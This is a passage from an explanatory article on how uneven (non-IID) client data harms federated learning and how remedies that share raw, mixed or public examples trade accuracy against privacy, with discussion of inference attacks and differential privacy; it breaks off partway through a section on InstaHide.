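# Fixing Non-IID Data in Federated Learning by Sharing Data, and What It Costs in Privacy

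## How separate datasets train one model, and what can leak

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, hold separately. Each client keeps its data, trains the model on it, and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinating server, which combines them into a new version for everyone. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but much of it is private. Federated learning lets that raw data stay on the device.

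Federated learning is usually either cross-silo, joining a few large organisations such as hospitals, or cross-device, joining very many small clients such as phones. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a review by Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), gives a range of 2 to 100 reliable clients for cross-silo learning and up to ten billion devices, with slow links and frequent dropouts, for cross-device learning.

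Clients rarely hold the same kind of data. A skin clinic and a heart clinic see different diseases, and two people's typed messages differ in vocabulary and subject. Researchers call such data non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed". A federated model trained on strongly non-IID data can be much worse than a model trained on the same data in one place. Many remedies give the clients something in common, such as a set of examples that all of them can train on. Those examples also come from somebody's data, so sharing them to improve accuracy can reduce privacy.

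### Federated averaging

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them in small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of examples, works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The basic federated algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, has the clients run SGD and the server average the results. One round goes like this:

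1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each chosen client divides its examples into batches and runs through all of them a set number of times, or epochs, taking one SGD step per batch. A client with 500 examples, batches of 50 and five epochs takes 50 steps.
3. Each client sends back its new weights, or the difference between the new weights and the old ones, which comes to the same thing.
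4. The server averages the clients' weights, counting each client in proportion to the number of examples it holds. The average is the model for the next round.

If each client takes a single step on all its data, the procedure reduces to ordinary gradient descent, a special case that McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD. FedAvg takes extra local steps to reduce communication, since phones compute quickly but upload slowly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, SGD on the pooled data needed 99,000 steps to reach 85% accuracy, and each step would require a round of communication in a federated system. FedAvg reached the same accuracy in 2,000 rounds, with the photographs distributed at random among 100 clients.

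McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition networks gave a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights. When both started from the same weights and then trained on different data, the average performed better than either network. FedAvg relies on this, so it sends every client the same starting model at each round.

### What makes data uneven

If examples are split among clients at random, each client's data resembles the whole, and a training step that helps on one client's data helps, on average, on everyone's. When the data is uneven, a step that helps one client may not help the others. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, describe three kinds of unevenness. The mix of classes can differ between clients, as when a hospital specialises in a few diseases. Features can differ within the same class,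 as when people write the same digit with different slants and stroke widths. The amount of data can also differ, with one client holding far more than another.

Li and colleagues tested four federated algorithms using nine datasets and six ways of dividing data among clients. Uneven features and uneven amounts of data had little effect on FedAvg's accuracy. Uneven classes hurt all four algorithms, most of all when each client held a single class. Most research on remedies therefore deals with uneven classes.

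Few real federated datasets are open to researchers, so experiments usually divide an ordinary dataset unevenly. McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST set of handwritten digits by label, cut it into 200 pieces and gave each of 100 clients two, so most clients held only two digits. A more adjustable method draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to one. All clients approach the same mix as the distribution's parameter α grows, and each ends up with one class as α shrinks to zero. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) uses this method to divide photographs among 100 clients, with 500 for each client.

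A common variant instead draws the share of each class that goes to each client. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, five clients receive 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3% of one class's examples. The draw repeats for each class, so clients differ in how much data they hold as well as in which classes. The two methods divide the data differently at the same α, so a reader comparing papers has to check which one each paper used. Published values of α range from 0.01, where most clients hold little beyond one or two classes, to 10,000, where the division is practically even. Researchers often use 0.1 for a "strongly" uneven division and 0.5 for a "moderately" uneven one.

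Nguyen and colleagues also warn that experiments with one fixed α tend to train faster and more smoothly than real deployments, because they vary the class shares but leave out the few clients with huge datasets, the devices that drop out, and the link between what data a client holds and when it is online. They recommend dividing data by natural units such as writer, user or hospital where possible. Accuracy figures from Dirichlet experiments, which make up much of the evidence on the remedies, are therefore probably somewhat higher than real deployments would achieve.

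### Why uneven data hurts

A small example shows how more local training can produce a worse model. Suppose the model is a single number x and there are two clients. The first client's error is x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. The second client's error is 9(x − 10)²/2, which is lowest at x = 10 and rises more steeply on either side. The sum of the two errors is lowest at x = 9. If each client takes one small step, the server averages the results, and they repeat this, x settles at 9. But if each client trains until it can improve no further, one returns 0 and the other returns 10, so the server's average is 5 after every round.

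Client drift is the pull of each client's model towards that client's own data. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) showed in *SCAFFOLD* that drift persists even when every client takes part in every round and uses all its data at every step, so it comes from the differences between clients, and better sampling does not remove it. They also proved that on some problems, FedAvg's error after R rounds is at least of the order of G²/R², where G measures how far the clients' gradients disagree. Smaller steps reduce the drift but slow training.

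Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, linked the damage to the earth mover's distance (EMD) between each client's mix of classes and the population's, which anyone can calculate from the class shares. They compared FedAvg's weights with those of a model that started from the same point and trained by SGD on the pooled data, and called the relative difference weight divergence. They proved that after each averaging step, the divergence is at most the previous divergence multiplied by a factor of at least one, plus a term that grows with the step size, the number of local steps, the size of the gradients, and the EMD. If all clients start from the same model, the whole divergence comes from the EMD.

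EMD here is the sum, over all classes, of the gap between the client's share of that class and the population's share. If there are ten equally common classes and a client holds only one of them, the gap is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for that class and 0.1 for each of the nine others, so the EMD is 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8. A client with two classes in equal parts has an EMD of 1.6, and a client whose mix matches the population has an EMD of 0. Half the EMD is the fraction of the client's data that would have to change class to match the population, which is 90% for the one-class client. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) averages the same distance over all clients, weighted by how much data each holds, to get one figure for the whole federation. This average can never exceed 2.

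Zhao and colleagues then measured accuracy with ten clients and small convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time. On CIFAR-10, SGD on the pooled data reached 81.51%. FedAvg reached 80.83% when the data was split randomly among clients, 67.00% when each client held two classes, and 43.85% when each held one. In separate runs, they varied EMD step by step on CIFAR-10, MNIST and recordings of ten spoken keywords.

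| EMD of each client | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | MNIST accuracy (%) | Spoken keywords accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.99 | 98.57 | 84.96 |
| 0.72 | 80.17 | 98.52 | 84.13 |
| 1.08 | 78.17 | 98.35 | 83.31 |
| 1.44 | 73.79 | 97.99 | 79.79 |
| 1.62 | 69.05 | 97.56 | 75.65 |
| 1.764 | 54.38 | 96.20 | 58.27 |
| 1.8 | 43.96 | 92.20 | 44.75 |

In the last two rows, the EMD is 1.764 and 1.8. With ten equal classes, a client at 1.8 draws all its data from one class, while a client at 1.764 draws 98.2% from one class. Changing less than 2% of each client's examples raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by ten points. Accuracy falls steeply near the one-class extreme, so a small shift away from it recovers a lot. This led Zhao and colleagues to give every client a small shared dataset.

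These figures are dated, and they come from an extreme case. Ten clients with one class each is close to the worst case for a federation, and Hsu and colleagues called such set-ups somewhat unrealistic. Several later algorithms also do much better than plain FedAvg without sharing any data. The simplest, tested by Hsu and colleagues, changes only the server, which keeps a running total of past updates and moves the model by that total. This technique, called momentum, keeps a round in which the sampled clients hold mostly cats and trucks from throwing the model off course. In their most uneven setting, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 30.1% to 76.9%, against 86.0% for pooled training. However, it is harder to tune when only a few clients report each round, because the range of learning rates that work becomes narrow.

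FedProx, introduced by Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, changes how clients train. It adds a penalty to each client's error that grows with the squared distance between the client's model and the one the server sent, which discourages the client's model from drifting far. They report test accuracy 22 percentage points higher than FedAvg on average in highly uneven settings. FedProx also keeps the unfinished work of slow devices, which FedAvg discards, so that figure does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

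SCAFFOLD estimates the drift and subtracts it. Each client records the direction in which its own data usually push the model, and the server keeps the average direction over all clients. At every local step, the client subtracts its own direction and adds the average one. In theory, the number of rounds SCAFFOLD needs does not depend on how different the clients are. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) explains that, with an ideal correction, all clients converge towards the same optimum. Karimireddy and colleagues tested SCAFFOLD on handwritten characters sorted by label and split among 100 clients. A simple classifier needed 152 rounds to reach 50% accuracy with SCAFFOLD and 428 with FedAvg, while FedProx had not reached it after 1,000. The gap in final accuracy was much smaller, with a two-layer network reaching 80.1% with SCAFFOLD and 78.7% with FedAvg. SCAFFOLD also roughly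 doubles the traffic, and every client has to store its correction between rounds, which is awkward for phones that may take part only once.

No algorithm in Li and colleagues' 2021 benchmark, which included FedAvg, FedProx and SCAFFOLD, performed best in every case. A remedy that shares data should therefore be compared with a well-tuned algorithm that shares none, and an improvement over the 44% reported in 2018 means little by itself. Better algorithms still cannot supply missing examples, so a client that has only cats will have no examples of other classes, however the server averages.

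### Who might learn what

Clients keep their raw data in every version of the procedure, but the updates they send can still reveal information about it. McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information about a client than the client's raw data, and will usually contain far less. They also gave an example of an update that reveals a lot. If a model represents a message only by which words occur in it, the gradient is non-zero only for words the user typed, so anyone who sees the gradient can tell which words those were.

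Three kinds of observer could learn about clients' private data. The server sees the most, since it receives each client's update in every round. Most research assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the updates. *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this a passive attack. In an active attack, a participant breaks the protocol, for instance by sending clients a doctored model that makes their updates more revealing. Other clients see the averaged model after every round. With many clients, the average hides each update fairly well, but in a federation of two equally weighted hospitals, each can subtract its own contribution from the average and recover the other's update exactly. The third kind of observer is a user of the finished model, who may have its weights or may only be able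 to query it.

These observers can learn several kinds of information. *Whispers of Data* (Ma et al., 2025) distinguishes membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set, from label-distribution inference, which estimates how a client's data divide among the classes. It also lists the guessing of attributes such as age or gender. The most serious leak is reconstruction, the recovery of a training example or something close to it.

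Knowing that someone's record was in a training set can reveal private information. If a model was trained on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a man's record was in the training set also learns his diagnosis. Membership inference works because models tend to fit examples they trained on better than examples they have never seen, and an attacker who holds the record can check how well the model fits it. The most informative measure is the share of true members the attack finds while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, or TPR at 1% FPR. Random guessing scores 1%. An attack that scores 20% identifies a fifth of the members with few false alarms, and an average over all records would hide this if the attack were useless on everyone else.

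A client's update leaks its label distribution through the last layer of the model. In a classifier, this layer usually contains one number per class, a bias, that raises or lowers the score of that class regardless of the input. With the usual error function, the gradient for a class's bias equals the average probability that the model gives the class minus the class's share of the client's data. Consider an untrained model that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%, and a client that holds one class and takes a single step on all its data. The gradient is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 for the class it holds and 0.1 for each of the others. Anyone who sees these ten numbers can tell exactly which class the client holds. Their absolute values add up to 1.8, which is the client's EMD, so the update also reveals the unevenness that harms training.

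After many local steps, updates reveal a client's class shares less directly, and attackers have to estimate them. In one early attempt, *Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning* (2019), the attacker is an ordinary participant who downloads the global model, trains it on one class at a time, and compares the resulting updates with how the global model actually changed. In *Fed-Listing* (2026), the attacker is an honest-but-curious server that wants one client's class shares. The server simulates federated training on an auxiliary dataset similar to the clients' data, where it knows the true shares, and trains a second model to predict class shares from updates. The result might reveal a phone user's interests, how many of a hospital's patients have a condition, or how many of a bank's loans went bad.

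An attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from gradients. In a layer where each unit multiplies the inputs by weights and adds a bias, the gradient for the unit's weights is the input times some number, and the gradient for its bias is that same number. For a single example, dividing the first by the second gives the exact input. With a batch, the gradients of all the examples add up, so the division gives a blend of the inputs. Attackers who cannot solve the equations directly can start from random images, compute the gradient those would produce, and adjust the images until it matches the one they saw. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), such attacks have spread from single images to large batches, to updates that accumulate over several rounds, and to text.

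Researchers disagree about how well these attacks work outside the laboratory. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested search-based attacks by an honest-but-curious server on modern image classifiers and object detectors. All three detectors resisted when clients trained normally, and the paper concluded that reconstruction "appears improbable" in such configurations, even from a batch of one. A year later, in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) solved the equations directly, using a method from error-correcting codes. A decoder for such codes finds a mixture with only one unknown, solves for it, subtracts it from the other mixtures, and repeats as more become solvable. An attacker who only observed honest training recovered 94–100% of batches of up to 128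 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, with the label of each. Attackers who could also tamper with the model recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred.

Both results can be right because they concern different attacks, and the 2026 result applies to a single round of FedSGD, where the client sends one clean gradient. FedAvg clients send the combined result of many training steps, which is harder to reconstruct data from. But the 2025 result covered only search-based attacks, and a newer, more direct attack succeeds at batch sizes where earlier ones failed to recover about half the batch. It would be rash to rely on the difficulty of today's attacks for protection.

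### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) offers a guarantee that does not depend on which attacks people have invented. The idea is to add randomness to whatever leaves the private data, so that the result would look much the same with or without any one person. Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one entry, and any set S of possible outputs,

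Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

In words, changing one entry can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, give or take δ. Smaller values protect more.

In a survey with one sensitive yes-or-no question, people can protect themselves by lying at random some of the time. To satisfy ε = 1 with δ = 0, they must lie at least 27% of the time. At ε = 8, they need to lie only about once in 3,000 answers. In membership inference, ε = 1 means that an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of members. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Real attacks may find far fewer members, but anyone who relies on ε = 8 is relying more on attacks being weak than on the mathematical guarantee.

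δ covers rare failures, and it has to be very small. A procedure that simply publishes each person's record with probability δ satisfies the definition, even with ε at zero. On a million records with δ = 0.00001, that would expose about ten people. A sensible δ is well below one divided by the number of records.

The protection that DP gives depends on what counts as "one entry". Under record-level DP, an entry is a single example, such as one scan or one message. Under client-level DP, it is everything that one client holds. Record-level protection weakens in proportion to the number of records a person contributes, so if each message has ε = 1, a phone with 500 messages has only ε = 500 as a whole, which is no meaningful protection. Client-level DP therefore suits phones, where one client is one person. Record-level DP suits hospitals, as long as each patient contributes one record or the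 accounting treats all of a patient's records as one. However, it doesn't guarantee that a hospital's label distribution stays hidden, since changing one patient barely alters the share of patients with a given disease. Ma et al. note that the added noise makes existing label-distribution attacks less accurate, but no formal bound guarantees this effect.

Two properties of DP shape almost every design. The first is composition, meaning that each new release from the same data weakens the protection. In the simplest accounting the ε values add, so 100 rounds at ε = 0.1 each come to ε = 10. Sharper accounting gives a smaller total. In the formula that Xu and colleagues use, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to the number of releases to keep the same protection, so a hundred times as many releases need noise with ten times the standard deviation. In federated training, clients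 send updates for hundreds or thousands of rounds, and each round weakens the protection further.

The other property is post-processing. Once an output is differentially private, anyone can copy it, train on it, publish it, or do anything else with it without further privacy loss, provided they do not go back to the original data. This holds because any conclusion drawn from the output corresponds to some set of outputs, and the definition covers every such set. A client can therefore release a differentially private summary of its data once and let others use it for a thousand rounds with no privacy loss beyond that of the initial release.

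### Where the missing information comes from

Post-processing makes it attractive to share something once at the start of training instead of protecting every update. But what the clients share has to be useful. A client with only cats can learn what trucks look like from another client's photographs, from blurred or synthetic versions of them, from predictions by models that have been trained on trucks, or from a public dataset, and all of these depend on someone's original photographs of trucks. Li and colleagues objected to the whole approach in their FedProx paper, arguing that sending local data to the server breaks the central promise of federated learning and that a shared dataset from elsewhere takes effort to collect or generate. Zhao and colleagues had already argued that their shared set was not sensitive because it was separate from the clients' data. That holds for photographs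 of trucks in a research benchmark, but it is much less obvious for chest scans, because any set good enough to help consists of other patients' scans.

Sharing also exposes data to more parties, because a shared example goes to every client, while in plain FedAvg only the server sees an individual client's update. Once clients have the example, they can't be made to delete it. Shao and colleagues observe that synthetic samples preserving more of the original data improve the model more but also raise the risk of a privacy breach.

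## Giving every client a small set of raw examples

The simplest remedy for a client that holds only cats is to send it photographs of everything else. Zhao and colleagues add a preparation stage to FedAvg that does this:

1. The server collects a set of labelled examples, with equal numbers from every class.
2. It trains a first version of the model, the warm-up model, on this set.
3. It sends each client the warm-up model and a random part of the set.
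4. Each client mixes the examples it receives into its own data, and ordinary FedAvg begins.

Clients receive the examples only once, before the hundreds of rounds in which the model is sent back and forth, so the examples add little traffic. According to Kopparapu and Lin (2020), in *FedFMC*, most of the leading methods for non-IID data at the time used some version of a shared set. *FederatedFactory* (2026) reports that averaging still collapses when clients have no class in common.

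### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Zhao and colleagues divided 40,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs among ten clients, giving each client 4,000 photographs from a single class. From the other 10,000, they drew balanced sets ranging in size from 2.5% to 25% of the clients' total data. The largest set used all 10,000.

In one series of runs, every client received the whole shared set and training started from random weights. Accuracy was about 44% without sharing, 74.12% with 4,000 shared images (a tenth the size of the clients' data), and 78.72% with the full 10,000. Pooled training had reached 81.51%, about three points higher than the result with the largest shared set.

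In another series of experiments, clients started from the warm-up model and received only a random part of the shared set. Giving each client half the set instead of all of it changed accuracy by less than one point. The best-known claim about the method, that 5% shared data raises accuracy by about 30 points, comes from this result. The server held 4,000 images, or 10% of the clients' total, and each client received 2,000 of them, or 5% of the total. But each client had only 4,000 images of its own, so the shared images increased its data by half.

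The comparison with 44% also overstates the method's benefit. The warm-up model, trained only on the shared images, reached about 60% before any client had done any training, and the server could have used it as it was. FedAvg on one-class clients did worse than that model, and the clients' 40,000 private images added only about 13 points to its accuracy. A good starting model is not enough without shared images either. When Zhao and colleagues started FedAvg on one-class clients from a pre-trained network and sent the clients no images, accuracy dropped during training, to 61.72%.

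### How sharing dilutes the unevenness

Suppose a client holds n examples, of which a share p_k(i) belongs to class i, and the share of that class in the whole population is p(i). The client adds s shared examples with the population's mix. Its new share of class i is

[n · p_k(i) + s · p(i)] / (n + s).

Subtracting p(i) gives the remaining gap, which is n/(n + s) times the old gap. This holds for every class, and the EMD is the sum of the gaps, so

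EMD after sharing = EMD before sharing × n/(n + s).

For a one-class client with 4,000 images of its own, adding 4,000 shared images lowers EMD from 1.8 to 0.9, and adding 2,000 lowers it to 1.2. Accuracy falls steeply at high EMD, so even the smaller reduction should recover most of the lost accuracy.

The formula can be checked against the results. Zhao and colleagues also measured accuracy without sharing at a range of EMD values, and interpolating between those measurements gives the accuracy to expect if only EMD mattered.

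| Shared images each client received | EMD after sharing | Accuracy expected from EMD alone (%) | Accuracy measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.8 | 44 | 44 |
| 2,000, with warm-up model | 1.2 | 77 | 72–73 |
| 4,000 | 0.9 | 79 | 74.12 |
| 8,000, with warm-up model | 0.6 | 80 | 77.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 81 | 78.72 |

Sharing recovers most of the loss, but always less than the formula suggests, likely because the clients see the same shared images. In the runs without sharing, each image belonged to one client, so the cat client's few truck images were different from the dog client's. With a shared set of 4,000, all ten clients see the same 400 truck images, and only the truck client has any others. The gap between the last two columns narrows as the shared set grows, which fits this explanation.

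The factor n/(n + s) is also the fraction of a client's local training that uses its own data, which limits the method. To cut its EMD to a third, a client has to do two thirds of its local training on images that every other client also has. If s grows large enough, the federation trains mostly on the shared set, and the private data that was the reason for using federated learning contributes little.

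The formula also shows that the effect of a shared set depends on how s compares with n, so a percentage of the total is a poor way to describe the set's size. Halving the EMD of a phone with 500 examples takes 500 shared examples, whether the federation has ten phones or ten million. If a hundred clients had split the same 40,000 images, each would have held 400, and the same "5%" would have given each client 2,000 more, five times its own data.

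### Whose examples they are

The claim that a separate shared set is not sensitive was true in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Sharing the set exposed no private data because CIFAR-10 is public, and the set matched the clients' images as closely as possible because both came from the same collection. A real federation can rarely find data that is both safe to share and this similar, since data that closely resembles private data usually comes from the same sort of people. In practice the examples have to come from an unrelated public dataset, from data the server already holds, or from the clients.

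Sharing a public dataset doesn't expose the private data of the clients' users or patients. Any privacy loss for the people in the dataset happened when it was published, and copying it to more clients adds little. The weakness is that public data may not match the clients' own data. *PubSwap* (2026), on training models from questions with checkable answers, assumes that the server and all clients can use a small public dataset. It gives the example of hospitals that keep their own MRI scans private and use a public MRI dataset as a common reference. That works where someone has published scans of the right organ, with the right diagnoses and from similar machines.

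When examples from the task aren't available, researchers sometimes use unrelated images. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity-based Federated Learning for Resolving Disparities in Medical Diagnosis* (2024) trains classifiers for melanoma and for pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday photographs in 100 classes, as its public dataset. It also includes results with a public medical dataset. Everyday photographs can give clients common inputs on which to compare their models, but they can't do what Zhao and colleagues' shared set did, because the dilution formula needs examples of the classes a client lacks, such as melanoma.

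**Data the server holds.** A company may have photographs that some users agreed to upload, and the organiser of a hospital network may have older records. Sharing this data reduces the privacy of the people in it, because every client can then see what only the server could see before. How well the data matches the clients' own depends on how the server got it. Users who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and treatments change over time. Kopparapu and Lin point to legal, social and technical barriers to sharing data that represents all devices. They also warn that a shared set may make the model unfair to some devices and easier to poison by planting harmful training examples. A planted example in the shared set affects every client's update in a round, rather than just one.

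Huang, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *LoAdaBoost*, tested the method on 30,000 real patient records from MIMIC-III, a database from one large American hospital. They used the drugs each intensive-care patient received in the first 48 hours to predict which patients would die. They kept 3,000 records for sharing, sorted the other 27,000 by age group and sex, and divided those among 90 clients with 300 each. Like Zhao and colleagues, they reasoned that sharing a separate set would breach nobody's privacy. But the set consisted of other patients' prescriptions and whether those patients had died. The experiment did no harm because researchers already have access to MIMIC-III, but a hospital that shared its own records in this way could not rely on that.

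They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5. FedAvg reached 0.784 with 27 shared records per client and 0.817 with 81. The score with 81 records is higher than the 0.789 FedAvg reached when they split the records at random and shared none, so the benefit can't have come only from making the clients' data more alike.

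However, on records from 30 separate hospitals, sharing lowered FedAvg's score from 0.651 to 0.625. The differences between these clients were real, and FedAvg without sharing did better with them than after Huang and colleagues shuffled the patients among the hospitals (0.569). Each hospital received only nine shared records, and since about 5% of patients in this database died, most hospitals probably received no record of a death. Huang and colleagues concluded that sharing is unnecessary where uneven data does no harm. Zhao and colleagues' theory covers uneven classes, so a federation whose clients differ in other ways should check whether those differences hurt its model before sharing any records.

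**Records from the clients** match the clients' data best because they are part of it. If every client gives up the same fraction of its records, the combined set has the population's mix of classes without anyone having to count them. Suppose each of Zhao and colleagues' ten clients gave up a tenth of its images. The set would contain 400 from each class, every client would receive 3,600 images from the others, and its EMD would fall from 1.8 to 0.85. That is a little lower than with 4,000 images from outside, because no client would receive more of its own class. However, the people whose data the clients were supposed to protect would lose their privacy to the server and to every other client.

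In *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021) call data sharing more effective than most federated algorithms on non-IID data, but object that giving clients parts of a shared dataset violates the privacy requirement that motivates federated learning. The objection seems too strong for public photographs, but it fully applies when the shared examples are clients' own records. They also mention schemes in which clients send some of their data only to the server. If the server trains on those records and shares only the model, other clients never see them, which reduces the privacy loss but doesn't eliminate it.

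### What sharing gives away

Anyone who receives a shared record can read it, whereas learning something from a client's update requires working backwards from it. The server can't recall a shared record, because it can't check that clients delete their copies, and some will have left the federation by then. In plain FedAvg, if a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can stop training on the record, and no other party ever held it. Once the record has gone to 30 hospitals, the original hospital can't stop the others from training on it. Even deleting every copy wouldn't remove what the model had already learned from the record. Differential privacy can't protect a record that has already been shared, because it has to add noise before the data leaves the hospital.

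Mixing in shared examples makes a client's data look more like everyone else's, but it hides little from the server. In the earlier example of a one-class client and an untrained model, adding an equal number of shared images halves the gradients for the class biases, from −0.9 and 0.1 to −0.45 and 0.05. The server knows the number and classes of the images it sent, so it can undo this effect exactly, here by doubling the gradients. A well-matched shared set may even help an attacker, because some attacks that estimate a client's class proportions need a practice dataset similar to the clients' data, and the server now has one.

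Choosing the set can leak information too. The server needs only a list of the classes to pick equal numbers from each, but equal numbers often don't match the real proportions. Suppose 5% of intensive-care patients die, and a hospital with 300 patients adds 300 shared records, half of them deaths. Its training data would then be 27.5% deaths, and the model would learn to greatly overestimate the risk. To match the true rate, the server has to know it, but Zhu and colleagues point out that the server doesn't know how the clients' data is distributed. It could ask each client for its class counts, but that would reveal the same information that label-distribution inference attacks are designed to recover.

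A server that knew the counts could also send each client only the classes it lacked, but for Zhao and colleagues' clients this would reduce the images sent by less than a fifth. A client holding only cat images needs 4,000 balanced images to bring its EMD down to 0.9, or about 3,270 if none of them are cats. That reduction hardly justifies making every client disclose what it holds.

### Sharing with the loss admitted

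Some researchers look for settings where people would accept the loss of privacy that comes with sharing data. In *Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning with Trusted Data Sharing for Non-IID Mitigation*, Jazi and Ben-Gal (2025) have clients share raw data only with peers they trust, such as friends, colleagues or research partners with a confidentiality agreement. There is no server, so each client trains on its own data, then averages its model with those of some of its neighbours. Jazi and Ben-Gal argue that such people often share data anyway, through group chats and shared folders, but they acknowledge that sharing raw data brings a privacy risk and say the method is not meant to replace ordinary federated learning.

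They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ten clients that each started with 1,000 images and had no classes in common. Each client sent a random 20%, 40% or 100% of its images to the others. Sharing 20% improved accuracy substantially with all four kinds of model they tried, and sharing more added little, especially after 40 rounds. FedProx, which shares no data, barely improved on FedAvg in some of the tests.

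To separate the effect of a better class mix from that of more data, the researchers topped up every client to 6,000 images from a "global pool". This makes the result harder to interpret because they don't give the pool's class mix. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so a client with a single class could not have reached 6,000 different images without adding other classes. If the pool supplied them, some of the better mix came from outside the circle of friends. Trust also transfers less easily than the argument assumes. Two hospitals may trust each other completely, but the patients chose only one of them, and a photograph in a group chat often shows people who aren't in the group.

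Makkonen, Niemelä and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Gradient Coding for Privacy-Flexible Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, instead treat a fraction c of each client's data as non-private. They note that some data may contain nothing sensitive and that some people may accept payment for sharing theirs. Before training begins, each client sends its non-private examples to d other clients chosen at random. They considered choosing the recipients optimally but decided against it because it would require every client to reveal its class counts.

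They measure unevenness as the squared distance between each class's distribution over the clients and an equal spread. For large classes, random sharing reduces this distance on average by a factor of at least (1 + dc)². If each client releases half its data to two others, dc is 1 and the squared distance falls to a quarter or less. For the same amount of copying, they find it better to release more examples to fewer clients. This spreads the privacy loss over more people, but fewer strangers see each person's data.

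Their experiment was small, with ten clients, 300 handwritten digits in total, and a simple linear classifier. As c rose from zero to a half, training became clearly faster, but final accuracy improved only slightly. The experiment didn't test client drift, because each client sent a single gradient per round, and without dropouts those gradients sum to the full gradient however unevenly the data is spread. Sharing helped because clients sometimes failed to respond, and other clients could use their copies of the missing examples. The benefit that Makkonen and colleagues prove for one-class clients shrinks to zero as the dropout rate does, and they leave FedAvg, with its many local steps, to future work.

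The analysis also assumes that the non-private fraction is the same in every class. That seems unlikely in a hospital. Patients with a broken wrist might well let other hospitals see their X-rays, while patients with HIV would be much less willing to release their records. The classes that people most want to keep private would be missing from the shared data, and a client with no examples of those classes would still have none to learn from.

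## Sharing mixed, partial or noised examples

A model can learn from images that no person would recognise, so several methods alter the examples before sharing them, by blending many into one, sharing only part of each, or adding noise. The privacy of each method depends on how much of the original examples an attacker can recover.

### Averages of many examples

In *FedMix* (Yoon, Shin and colleagues, 2021), each client splits its examples into groups and averages the images in each group pixel by pixel. It averages the labels too, so a group of three cats and one dog is labelled "75% cat, 25% dog". Before training starts, the client sends these averages to the server, which passes them on to all the clients.

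The method builds on Mixup, a training technique that blends two images, say 95% of one and 5% of another, and trains the model to predict the same blend of their labels. If clients could see each other's photographs, each could blend its own with everyone else's. Yoon and colleagues showed that averages give nearly the same effect. Let x and y be a client's own image and label, x′ and y′ another client's, and λ the small share of the other client's image in the blend. If ℓ(x, y) is the model's error, the error on the blend is approximately

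(1 − λ) · ℓ((1 − λ)x, y) + λ · ℓ((1 − λ)x, y′) + λ · (∂ℓ/∂x) · x′.

This formula is linear in the other client's image and label, so averaging it over a hundred such images gives the same result as inserting their average once. The client therefore never needs any of those images individually.

On CIFAR-10, with 60 clients holding two classes each, FedMix raised accuracy from 73.8% to 81.2%. Blending the raw images reached 88.2%. The number of images in each average made little difference to FedMix, which reached 81.4% with five images per average and 81.2% when each client averaged all its images.

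An average of several hundred photographs is a blur, but the average of their labels gives the exact share of each class in the client's data. The server therefore receives directly what label-distribution inference attacks try to estimate. Yoon and colleagues also warn that small groups may reveal individual images and that updated averages may expose whatever has changed. If a hospital sends the average of 100 scans, then adds a new patient's scan and sends the average of all 101, the server can recover the new scan by subtracting 100 times the first average from 101 times the second. An attacker who knows all but one of the images in a group can recover the remaining one in the same way. FedMix does not provide differential privacy, which would protect against this attacker.

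### Encoded mixtures

InstaHide, which Huang, Song, Li and Arora proposed in 2020, also scrambles the blended images. In its strongest version, a client blends two private images with four public ones, using random weights that add up to one, and then randomly flips the signs of pixel values. It blends the labels of the two private images with the same weights. The client makes new encodings for every pass through its data, and the server trains on these without receiving the originals.

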